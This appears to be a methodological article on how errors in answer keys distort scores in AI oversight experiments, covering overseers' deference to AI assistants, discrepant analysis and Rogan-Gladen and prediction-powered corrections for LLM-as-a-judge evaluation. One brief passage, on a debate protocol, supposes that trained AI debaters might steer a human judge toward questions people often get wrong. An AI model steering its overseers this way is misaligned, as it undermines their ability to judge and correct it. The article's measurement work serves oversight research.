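The mathematicians made the final decisions, and the corrected answers are probably better than the old ones. But comparing a key with a model's answers exposes only errors that the model doesn't share. Suppose a key for 1,000 two-answer items has 100 errors, and the overseer, following her AI assistant, repeats 20 of them. She scores six percentage points below her true accuracy. The key's writers then study the assistant's answers and fix the 80 errors that the assistant didn't repeat. The key is much better, but the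 overseer shares every error that remains, so she now scores two points above her true accuracy.

A second pass by the same model can repeat the mistakes of the first. For *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote short messages to fit chosen answers. In a blind second pass, the same model saw only the message and the options, and the researchers kept the item if the model picked the chosen answer. They acknowledge that this can't remove an error common to both passes, and they used a model from another family to estimate how many errors were left.

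Agreement between different models doesn't prove that the key is sound either. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had seven raters judge whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 research questions. The raters were five AI models, a human non-expert involved in the project, and a professional team of human annotators. Mao measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

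| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| Each model and the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

If one of those two frontier models had written the key and the other had been the overseer, the overseer would have scored 74%, since they gave the same label on 67 of 90 items. Each model's kappa with the professional team was only 0.21. This doesn't show that the models made the same mistakes, because the humans didn't agree on the right labels either. Mao attributes the disagreement to the labels, which left too much room for interpretation. The highest kappa between any two models, 0.71, was partly an artefact of both mostly using the same two of the four labels. Still, a high score against a model-written key could reflect an interpretation of the task that models share but people don't.

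### Feedback and deference

Overseers can learn the key's errors during the experiment if they see the keyed answers, as they did in the 2022 sandwiching experiment and in the debates run by Michael and colleagues. They can apply what they learn to later questions only when a mistake recurs, for example because the key's author misunderstood a legal rule. An overseer who loses a mark for applying the rule correctly may apply it the author's way from then on, especially if she is paid per mark. Withholding feedback from a random half of participants would show how much feedback changes scores, though some of the change would come from real learning.

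Deference to an AI assistant can have a similar effect without any feedback. In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions on law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final verdict. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

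The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, about as often as GPT-4. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several said they accepted the answer because they found nothing that contradicted it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. They suspect that its participants deferred to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the suspicion, but harder questions might also take more messages. The pattern didn't appear in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read,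 so they couldn't already know the answers.

Suppose an overseer follows this strategy on 1,000 two-answer items. She knows the answers to 40% and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. The AI is right on 75% of items and repeats 60 of the key's 100 errors. If the items she knows are spread evenly, she is truly right on 85% and repeats 36 of the key's errors, so she scores 82.2%. Protocol B's overseers are also right on 85%, but they score 78% because their errors are independent of the key's.

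Deferring to the AI raises an overseer's score only if the AI shares enough of the key's errors. If the AI gives the true answer where the key is wrong, an overseer who trusts it is marked wrong. In the study with 106 participants, experts had verified the answers, so the study is good evidence that people defer but gives little evidence of how often they share a key's mistakes.

### When every model disagrees with the key

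When all the models reject the keyed answer to an item, they may share a mistake or the key may be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes 134 such items out of 1,500 in MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. On each, every usable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the key. The researchers call these items only "candidates" for correction, because when two of their models were both marked wrong, the two chose the same option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the items to break the link between the models' answers lowered this figure to 26–27%.

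Human review of similar cases has often favoured the models. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two models checked whether summaries were faithful to their source texts. When the models agreed with each other but not with the original label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. These rates justify re-marking every such item, but replacing the labels automatically would have introduced an error in 13% to 29% of these cases.

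Reviewing only disagreements also leaves *r* unknown. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which the best models and the human annotators had disagreed. Many of the apparent model errors were annotator errors, and in a few cases the right label was one that neither had chosen. The study did not review the records on which models and annotators agreed, and it speculates that shared errors there are very rare or nonexistent because those records are probably easier. But if models and annotators share a misconception, both can find a record easy and still label it wrongly.

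### Practical checks

Scoring easy and hard items separately can reveal shared mistakes that the overall score hides. Experts should sort the items without looking at the key, for example by estimating how many specialists would get each one right. Suppose re-marking shows that the key is wrong on 40% of 200 hard items. An overseer who never repeated the key's errors could score at most 60% on them. If she scores 68%, she must have repeated at least a fifth of the errors, even if her score on the whole test is well below the overall ceiling. The 40% estimate has to be fairly precise, though. If it came from re-marking only 50 of the hard items, the ceiling on those items could be as high as 72%, and she could have scored 68% without repeating any errors.

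Experimenters can also give a random half of the overseers a different AI assistant. If protocol A's overseers score 80.8% with the original assistant and 70% with the replacement, the original may be repeating the key's errors, or the replacement may be worse. Experimenters can test this by comparing the two groups on items with independently verified answers. If both groups do equally well on those items but differ on the rest, shared errors are the more likely cause.

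An assistant from a different company may still make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Li and colleagues found that nine-model panels with at most one model per developer made errors that were barely more diverse than those of random nine-model panels. Choosing models by the measured overlap in their errors worked much better. Replacing at most two members this way in panels of the five or seven most accurate models raised the panel's effective size by 25% to 56% with no loss of accuracy. An experimenter should therefore choose the replacement assistant by comparing its mistakes with the original's on verified items. If the score doesn't change after the swap, both assistants may still share the key's errors.

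The most direct check is to have an expert from outside the key's tradition, such as someone trained in another country or from other textbooks, answer the items without seeing the key or any AI answer, using primary sources where possible. She should also re-mark some of the items on which overseer and key agree, since every shared error on a two-answer test is among them. If errors were independent, 25 of protocol A's 700 matches would be shared errors, or about 4%. With 79 copied errors in 808 matches, the share would be about 10%. A random sample of matches can therefore be used to estimate *r*. Without this check, an evaluator might wrongly assume independence and correct the 80.8% to 88.5%, when the true figure is 75%.

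Even an outside expert may hold the same mistaken belief as everyone else. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses a version of this problem in a post on debate and proposes a protocol that could tolerate human errors on a small share of questions, even if no one knows which ones. A commenter asked how anyone could verify that share when the questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers to compare against.

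The post warns that trained debaters might steer the human towards unusual questions that people often get wrong. If they do, a low shared-error rate on an ordinary test set would be weak evidence of a low rate on the questions that come up in a real debate.

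## Dealing with overseers who are right against the key

In the running example, the key marks 300 of the 1,000 verdicts under protocol A as errors, but 75 of those 300 are correct. If the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, the share of marked errors that are really correct verdicts is

*ae* / [*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)]

The table works this out for 1,000 two-answer items with *e* at 10%.

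| True accuracy | Marked errors | Correct verdicts among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 92% |

At 90% accuracy, the overseer matches the key, and each is right in half of their disagreements. On two-answer items, an overseer who is more accurate than the key is right in most of their disagreements, however many errors the two share. Marking her correct verdicts as errors also misleads anyone who reads the marked errors to find out where a protocol fails. At 99% accuracy, only 9 of the 108 verdicts marked as errors would be real errors.

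### Re-marking only the disagreements

Having experts recheck only the disputed items, and restore any marks the overseer deserved, can overstate the overseer's accuracy. Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. If the experts make no mistakes on the 300 disputed items, they restore 75 marks and protocol A's score rises from 70% to 77.5%, which is higher than its true accuracy of 75%.

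The extra 2.5 points come from the 25 items on which overseer and key are both wrong. Those items are among the 700 agreements, which already earned marks. The experts see only items that earned no mark, so they can add marks but never remove one. On two-answer items, perfect re-marking of the disagreements always gives a score of *a* + *r*, the true accuracy plus the shared-error rate. If *r* were 8%, re-marking would raise the score from 81% to 83%, which would overstate true accuracy by eight points instead of six.

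The raw score is off by 2*r* − *e* and the rescored one by *r*, so rescoring is more accurate only if the overseer repeats fewer than a third of the key's errors. If the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, the overseer must be right more than two thirds of the time. Protocol A meets this condition, but the unaided overseer doesn't. She is right on 60% of items, and rescoring would move her score from 58% to 64%.

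Careless re-marking also raises the score. Suppose the key is perfect, the overseer is right on 75% of 1,000 items, and the re-markers are wrong on 5%. They would wrongly side with her on about 12 of her 250 mistakes and increase her score to about 76%.

### Two recent re-checks of answer keys

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* shows how large the adjustment can be. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini classify 200 statements about the minimum wage as arguing for it, arguing against it or making no argument. The 46 records they reviewed, described earlier, were all the statements on which at least one model disagreed with the human annotators' label.

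| Model | Disagreements with the label | Model right | Both wrong | Original score | Score after restoring marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 13 | 1 | 84.5% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 35 | 10 | 4 | 82.5% | 87.5% |

The researchers warn against treating the last column as the models' real accuracy yet, because they hadn't reviewed the statements on which the models and annotators agreed. GPT-4o's true accuracy would fall back to 84.5% if it and the annotators were both wrong on just 13 of the 169 statements they agreed on.

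A group of models can also be used to check a key. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They reviewed the key by hand wherever at most one model had matched it, and found two wrong answers, both in a high-school exam. One question asked for the sampling methods used in three examples, and the key had swapped the first two. That exam had 25 multiple-choice questions, so the two corrections could change a model's score by eight percentage points.

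The corrections look sound, since people made them after checking the original exam materials. The search was narrow, though, because a key error went unflagged if even two models repeated it. If each of the 15 models independently had a 10% chance of repeating a given error, the rule would flag it about 55% of the time, and if the chance were 20%, only about 17% of the time. The procedure could find only errors that almost every model rejected, although McGee and colleagues describe the key as verified.

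### The dispute in medicine

The medical argument over discrepant analysis centred on tests that detect an infection by amplifying the microbe's DNA. Researchers compared these tests with culture and reported their sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 80 of them and gives no false positives. The new test detects 90% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people, and its errors are independent of culture's. Researchers then use a perfect third test to settle every disagreement between the two.

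| | True value | Measured against culture | After settling disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 98% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

The new test finds 18 infections that culture missed, and these count as false alarms when the test is scored against culture. Rechecking the patients on whom the two tests disagree moves those 18 to the infected group, which corrects the estimated specificity. But two infected patients tested negative on both tests, so nobody rechecked them. They stay in the uninfected group, which makes the estimated sensitivity too high.

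Defenders of the practice relied on specificity. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, reports their claim that the resolved figure is usually less biased than the culture-based one and has little appreciable bias. The claim holds in this example, but Hadgu rejected it and called the method unscientific. A year later, in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, he endorsed another researcher's hypothetical example in which the practice greatly inflated a test's apparent performance. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* also found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends partly on the new test's accuracy.

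The defence is weakest when the two tests miss the same infections. If the new test found all 80 infections that culture found and 10 of the 20 that culture missed, its true sensitivity would still be 90%. Its measured sensitivity would be 100% both before and after the disagreements were settled, because both tests would miss the other 10 infections.

The US Food and Drug Administration sided with the critics in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, which tells researchers not to report sensitivity or specificity from a table revised in this way, even if the third test is a proper reference standard. To get unbiased estimates, they must also apply that reference standard to at least some of the patients on whom the two tests agreed. Repeating either of the original tests doesn't help. In an oversight experiment, that would be like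 asking the key's author or the overseer to look again.

Some studies have continued the practice despite the guidance against it. A 2021 study of a chlamydia test, *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, used a third test only to settle disagreements between the first two. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, settling disagreements raised a test's measured sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. Part of that rise may be a fair correction, but nobody can tell how much without also checking the cases where the tests agreed.

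### Re-marking a sample of the agreements

To correct for errors in the key, an oversight experiment should re-mark every item on which the overseer and the key disagreed, plus a random sample of those on which they agreed, weighted to represent all the agreements. The re-markers should again work blind and get all the items in one shuffled set. If they received only disputed items, they would know that someone had already questioned each keyed answer.

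For protocol A, the experimenter re-marks all 300 disagreements and a random 140 of the 700 agreements. The re-markers find 75 correct verdicts among the disagreements and 5 wrong ones among the sampled agreements. Each sampled agreement stands for five, so the estimate is 25 shared errors:

(700 − 25 + 75) / 1,000 = 75%

The same procedure works when the overseer has copied from the key's source. With *r* at 8%, she agrees with the key 810 times and disagrees 190 times, and she is right in 20 of the disagreements. A random sample of 162 agreements should contain about 16 shared errors, which implies 80 in total. The estimate is (810 − 80 + 20)/1,000, again 75%.

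Shared errors are rare, so the sample of agreements has to be large enough to estimate how many there are. Five errors in 140 items give a 95% interval of 1.5% to 8.1% for the error rate, or 11 to 57 shared errors among all the agreements, so protocol A's accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 76%. Even so, checking 440 items this way gives a margin of about two points either way, compared with about three if the experimenter had drawn 440 items at random from the whole test and counted the correct verdicts.

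Re-marking also has to be very accurate, because most of the agreements are right. If the re-markers were wrong on 5% of items, independently of both the overseer and the key, they would reject about 34 of the 675 correct agreements, which is more than the number of real shared errors. The expected estimate would be 72.5%, the same score she would get against a key with a 5% error rate. Re-marking in effect replaces the key's errors with the re-markers' errors, so it is worth doing only if the re-markers are clearly more accurate than the key.

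Medical researchers have proposed similar repairs. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed modified forms of discrepant analysis that also re-test some agreements, and concluded that it was still unclear whether they removed enough of the bias. The third test is itself imperfect in the practice they describe, which alone would justify that doubt.

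### Re-marking to compare two protocols

According to the FDA, settling two methods' disagreements with a proper reference standard can show which method is right more often, but not by how much. This limit applies to sensitivity and specificity, because calculating them requires knowing how many of the patients on whom the methods agree are infected, and those patients weren't checked. The difference in overall accuracy is easier to find, because those same patients add nothing to it.

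An experimenter who only wants to know how much better protocol B is than protocol A can therefore re-mark just the items on which their verdicts differ. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that both protocols are tested on the same 1,000 questions, and that B alone is right on 150 and A alone on 50. Against a key with 10% independent errors, B appears to be right on 140 of these 200 items and A on 60, a gap of eight percentage points. Re-marking the 200 items accurately restores the true gap of ten points. The other 800 items don't need re-marking, even where the key is wrong.

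The re-markers' errors still affect the result. If the re-markers are wrong on 5% of the 200 items, independently of both protocols, the measured gap will be nine points. If they learned from the same textbook as protocol A's assistant, they will tend to favor A.

Each correction to the key must apply to both protocols. Suppose again that A's overseers copied 79 of the key's 100 errors, and that the experimenter rescores each protocol using only its own disagreements with the key. A rises from 80.8% to 82.9% and B from 78% to 86.5%, so the gap is 3.6 points instead of ten. B's overseers were right on 85 of the wrongly keyed items, so rescoring B must have revealed at least 64 of the errors that A's overseers copied, yet A keeps credit for all 79.

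With more than two possible answers, the experimenter needs the overseers' verdicts, not just their marks, because two overseers may give different answers that the key marks wrong, and one of those answers may be right. If several people judge each item under each protocol, the useful measure is the difference between protocols in the share of people who chose each answer. For example, if nine of ten overseers say "yes" under B and six of ten do under A, the item gives B a 0.3-mark advantage if the true answer is "yes" and A the same advantage if it is "no". An experimenter short of expert time should start with the items where this difference is largest, whichever protocol scores higher on them under the key.

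The argument-classification study fits this pattern. Its review covered every answer from either model that differed from the label, so it included every statement on which the models disagreed. The researchers found that GPT-4o did better than o3-mini in the review, largely because it was more cautious and more often answered "no argument", which often turned out to be correct. If the review was accurate, GPT-4o's true lead over o3-mini on these 200 statements is 3.5 points, even though neither model's rescored accuracy can be trusted.

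### The JEV adjudication

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, provide a good template for this kind of re-marking. They compared two AI models as judges of other models' answers. JEV is a cheap commercial system that returns a verdict and probabilities without explanation, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a much more expensive reasoning model. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick which of two answers to a difficult question is correct, JEV scored 14.6 points lower than Astra. The team wanted to know whether wrong labels could explain the gap.

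The team took a 990-item subset of three benchmarks and re-marked the 163 items on which at least one judge had contradicted the label. On 108 of these, only one judge had matched the label. The team added 20 controls on which both judges had matched it. A team member re-marked all 183 items using a form that hid the labels and the judges' verdicts and shuffled the order of the answers in each pair. Before any re-marking began, the team fixed the procedure and named the JudgeBench gap as the main result.

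| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the better of two responses | Pick the correct one of two answers | Decide whether evidence supports an answer |
| Items in the subset | 400 | 350 | 240 |
| Items on which only one judge matched the label | 29 | 69 | 10 |
| Decided for GPT-6 / for JEV / undecided | 17 / 5 / 7 | 57 / 1 / 11 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| JEV's lead by the original labels | −1.3 points | −14.6 points | +0.8 points |
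| JEV's lead after re-marking | −3.0 points | −16.0 points | −2.5 points |

The new JudgeBench gap is (1 − 57)/350, or −16 points. Wrong labels had made JEV look slightly better than it was. Even if all 11 undecided items had gone to JEV, it would still have trailed by nearly 13 points. The re-marking reversed the order of the two judges on HaluEval, though only ten items separated them.

The weakest part of the design is the check on the person doing the re-marking. The team planned to use a second human but used another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. An author settled the 39 items on which the person and the model disagreed. Where they agreed, the person's decision stood, so a mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed. The RewardBench result deserves the least confidence because they agreed on only 58% of its items, compared with 83.5% for JudgeBench and 92.9% for HaluEval. The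 better response in RewardBench is often a matter of taste.

Errors in HaluEval's key also heavily penalised two good judges, JEV and GPT-6. Both contradicted the label on 26 of the 240 answers, and the re-marking found them right on 24 of those. With the labels corrected, JEV's score rises from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. Li and colleagues rightly present these figures as a sensitivity analysis, not as new accuracies. Both judges matched the label on another 204 answers, and the team checked only six of those. All six labels were correct, but a sample that small could easily miss a few errors shared by the key and both judges. If there were ten such errors among the 204, both corrected scores would be about four points too high, and GPT-6 would still lead by 2.5 points.

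## Correcting a score when the key's error rate is known

An experimenter who knows how often the key is wrong can correct a score without finding out which items are wrongly keyed. If the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, the earlier formula, *m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*ec*, leaves only *a* unknown. Collecting the terms in *a* gives *m* = *a*[1 − *e*(1 + *c*)] + *ec*, and so

*a* = (*m* − *ec*) / [1 − *e*(1 + *c*)]

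On two-answer items *c* is 1, so protocol A's measured score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%, its true accuracy. Subtracting 0.10 removes the score that an always-wrong overseer would get by matching the key's mistakes. Dividing by the shrink factor, *J* = 0.80, then rescales the remaining range to run from 0 to 100%.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on working out how common a disease is from a survey that used an imperfect test:

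true prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an overseer, the share testing positive corresponds to her measured score, and the true prevalence corresponds to her true accuracy. Substituting 1 − *e* for the key's sensitivity and 1 − *ec* for its specificity gives the formula above.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly gave negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the survey is compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate,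 which is imprecise because it is based on only 32 people.

Correcting a score also widens its confidence interval. If *e* is known exactly, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/*J*, so protocol A's margin of error on 1,000 items rises from 2.8 points to 3.6. If *e* is estimated by re-marking a separate sample of 200 items, the margin rises to about 4.4 points, which gives the corrected score an interval of 71% to 79%.

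An error in *e* changes the corrected score by a similar amount. Assuming 5% instead of 10% gives a corrected score of 72%, and assuming 15% gives 79%. At 30% the corrected score reaches 100%, and any higher value puts it above 100%.

A corrected score above 100% means that the measured score is above the ceiling of 1 − *e*. On a 200-item test with *e* at 10%, an overseer whose true accuracy is 98% would get such a result by chance about one time in four. Many analysts cap these values at 100%, but they should also report the uncapped figure, because a large excess means that at least one assumption has failed.

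If two protocols have the same *J*, correcting their scores changes neither their order nor the statistical significance of the gap. Protocol B's measured lead of eight points becomes ten, but the standard error of that lead grows in the same proportion. The correction therefore can't restore the statistical power that an experiment lost to errors in the key.

### When the key is wrong more often about one answer

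Suppose an overseer judges whether each of 1,000 programs is sound or faulty, and a set of tests serves as the key. Half of the programs are sound. The tests wrongly fail 4% of the sound programs and wrongly pass 16% of the faulty ones, so the key's overall error rate is still 10%. The overseer is right about 95% of the sound programs and 55% of the faulty ones, or 75% overall.

The overseer agrees with the tests on 72.4% of the programs. The single-rate formula corrects this to 78%, which is three points too high. Both she and the tests make most of their mistakes on faulty programs, so their errors overlap more than the formula assumes, even though the errors are independent within each class of program.

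Gart and Buck published a correction for this situation in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published an equivalent one in 1981. It amounts to applying the Rogan-Gladen estimator separately to each group of verdicts. If the tests pass *k* of the *n* programs in a group, the estimated number of sound programs in that group is

[*k* − *n*(1 − specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity (0.96) and specificity (0.84) are those of the tests.

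| Overseer's verdict | Programs | Tests pass | Estimated sound | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 700 | 492 | (492 − 112)/0.80 = 475 | 225 |
| Faulty | 300 | 68 | (68 − 48)/0.80 = 25 | 275 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 500 | 500 |

The overseer was right about 475 of the 500 sound programs and 275 of the 500 faulty ones, which gives the true 75%.

The correction needs the key's error rate among items with each true answer, which differs from its error rate among items with each keyed answer. Here the tests pass 16% of faulty programs, but 14.3% of the programs they pass are faulty. An experimenter who re-marks a sample of passed programs will be estimating the second figure, but the formula needs the first.

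The key's error rate may also depend on an item's difficulty. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen estimator to human reviewers of machine-vibration recordings. It assumed a false-positive rate of 5–10% for recordings with clear sounds and 15–30% for a pool with many hard cases, and corrected each pool separately. In the earlier example, protocol C scored higher than protocol D despite being worse. Correcting both scores with a single 10% error rate still leaves C ahead, with 89.9% to D's 87.4%. Correcting the easy and hard items separately recovers the true figures, 83.6% for C and 85.4% for D. But *J* is only 0.2 on the 200 hard items, so D's corrected score on them has a margin of error of about 34 points either way.

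### How the corrections performed in simulations

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the Staquet correction against Brenner's 1996 correction. They simulated 200 datasets at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 patients, with 30% of patients diseased. The reference standard was better than the index test in one scenario, worse in another, and equally good in the third. The errors of the two tests were independent within the diseased and healthy groups.

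The Staquet correction recovered the true sensitivity and specificity in all three scenarios. When the index test was better than the reference, the correction overstated sensitivity unless there were more than about 200 patients. This matters for experiments whose overseers may outperform the key. Brenner's correction did worse than no correction. The methods agree when the reference is perfect. They also give similar sensitivities when nearly everyone has the disease and similar specificities when almost nobody does.

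The researchers then varied the disease rate from 0 to 100%. Below 10% and above 90%, the Staquet correction could produce impossible values, because it was dividing by a number close to zero. At a disease rate of 1%, the average estimated sensitivity was about five trillion. An experimenter can usually avoid this by including enough items of each class, but it is a risk when few of the test's solutions contain a flaw.

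Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also reanalysed data from real patients, including a comparison of a cell test for precancerous anal lesions with biopsy in 261 patients. The correction raised the cell test's sensitivity from 65% to 89% and its specificity from 89% to 96%. The paper's interval for the corrected sensitivity, 79% to 95%, is narrower than the interval before correction. It is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty that the correction adds. The counts in the table imply a margin of about 20 points either way, even if the assumed error rates for biopsy are exactly right.

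In a second dataset, dentists' visual inspection served as the reference for early tooth decay. Earlier studies had put its sensitivity and specificity at about 80%, but here the dentists found decay in 92% of the teeth. Even if every tooth were decayed, an inspection with those error rates would be expected to find decay in only about 80% of them. The correction estimated that 120% of the teeth were decayed and lowered the estimate of one device's specificity from 81% to 4%. The error rates from the earlier studies were evidently wrong for these teeth or these dentists.

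### Errors shared with the key

If an overseer repeats many of the key's mistakes, the correction can make her score less accurate. In the earlier re-marking example, where *r* is 8%, protocol A's overseers are right on 75% of items but score 81%. The formula raises their score to (0.81 − 0.10)/0.80 = 89%, which increases the error from six points to almost 14.

On two-answer items, the corrected score is off by 2(*r* − *r*₀)/*J*, where *r* is the shared-error rate and *r*₀ is its value under independence. If the overseer's accuracy *a* is 75% and the key's error rate *e* is 10%, correcting brings the score closer to the truth only if the overseer repeats fewer than about 36 of every 100 key errors. An overseer whose errors were independent of the key's would repeat 25, so about 11 more would cancel the benefit of correcting. An AI assistant that learned from the same textbook as the key's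 author could lead the overseer to repeat that many.

Correcting each class separately doesn't solve this problem if the overseer and the key make the same mistakes within a class. In the 2021 simulations, the Staquet and Brenner corrections both failed when the two tests' errors were clearly correlated. The Staquet correction did better than Brenner's when the correlation was close to zero.

### Correcting an AI judge

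AI researchers now use the Rogan-Gladen estimator when one model grades another's answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The AI judge marks a large set of answers, and people label a smaller calibration set to measure how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The judge's marks correspond to the flawed key, and the formula assumes the human labels are correct.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. Such a judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is higher. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, the corrected estimates were close to the true values, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The paper also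 explains how to divide the calibration labels between right and wrong answers to get the narrowest interval. For example, if the judge makes most of its mistakes on right answers, more of the labels should go to right answers.

Anyone with enough human labels to correct a score could instead use them to score the model directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise, assuming an unlimited supply of AI-judged answers. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, and even then the correction is more precise only when the model's true accuracy falls within a limited range. For a judge with a 10% error rate, that range is 17% to 83%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise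 than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the labels or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, so a corrected score estimates how the human labellers would have marked the answers. If the labellers are wrong on 10% of two-answer items, a perfectly corrected score for protocol A is still 70%. Reaching its true accuracy of 75% requires a second correction for the labellers' errors.

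### Prediction-powered inference

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, measures directly how far the key's marks are from the truth for the overseer being scored. The experimenter re-marks a random sample of the test and calculates

estimated *a* = *a*ₛ + λ(*m* − *m*ₛ)

Here *a*ₛ is the overseer's true accuracy on the re-marked sample, *m*ₛ is her measured score on the same items, and *m* is her measured score on the rest. In the original version λ is 1, but a later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate.

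The method doesn't assume independent errors. If protocol A's overseers and the key are both wrong on 8% of items, the overseers should score 81% against the key in the sample and 75% against the re-marked answers. Subtracting the six-point difference from their score on the other items gives 75%, where the Rogan-Gladen estimator gave 89%. With 200 of 1,000 items re-marked, the margin is about five points either way, compared with six using the 200 re-marked verdicts alone.

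*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that, for right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three rival models on Chatbot Arena, using human votes for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons with each rival.

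| Method | Width of 90% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | 27–30 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals cover most of the possible range, which makes them useless in practice. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so the PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks. The AI judges added little information because they were only slightly better than chance on several of these comparisons.

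A practical advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that it can use error rates measured on items outside the test. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the model was more accurate on the calibration set than on the test, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that situation, so its re-marked sample has to come from the test being scored.

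### Borrowing error rates from another model

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct another model's score. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, acted as judges. Each read a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's key supplied the true result.

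On the 717 biology questions, both judges assessed Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large, for example, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and compared the two models on the rest, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
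|---|---|---|
| *J* on Gemma 3's answers | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| *J* on Qwen's answers | 0.382 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3's true lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Lead by the judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw marks put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with borrowed error rates made its lead about two to two and a half times as large. The 95% intervals for the corrected leads, −49 to −19 points and −34 to −12 points, exclude both zero and the true difference. A correction that uses the same error rates for both models only divides the raw gap by *J*, so it can't fix a reversed ranking. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals more than 95 points wide. PPI++ put the right model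 ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when *J* is this low.

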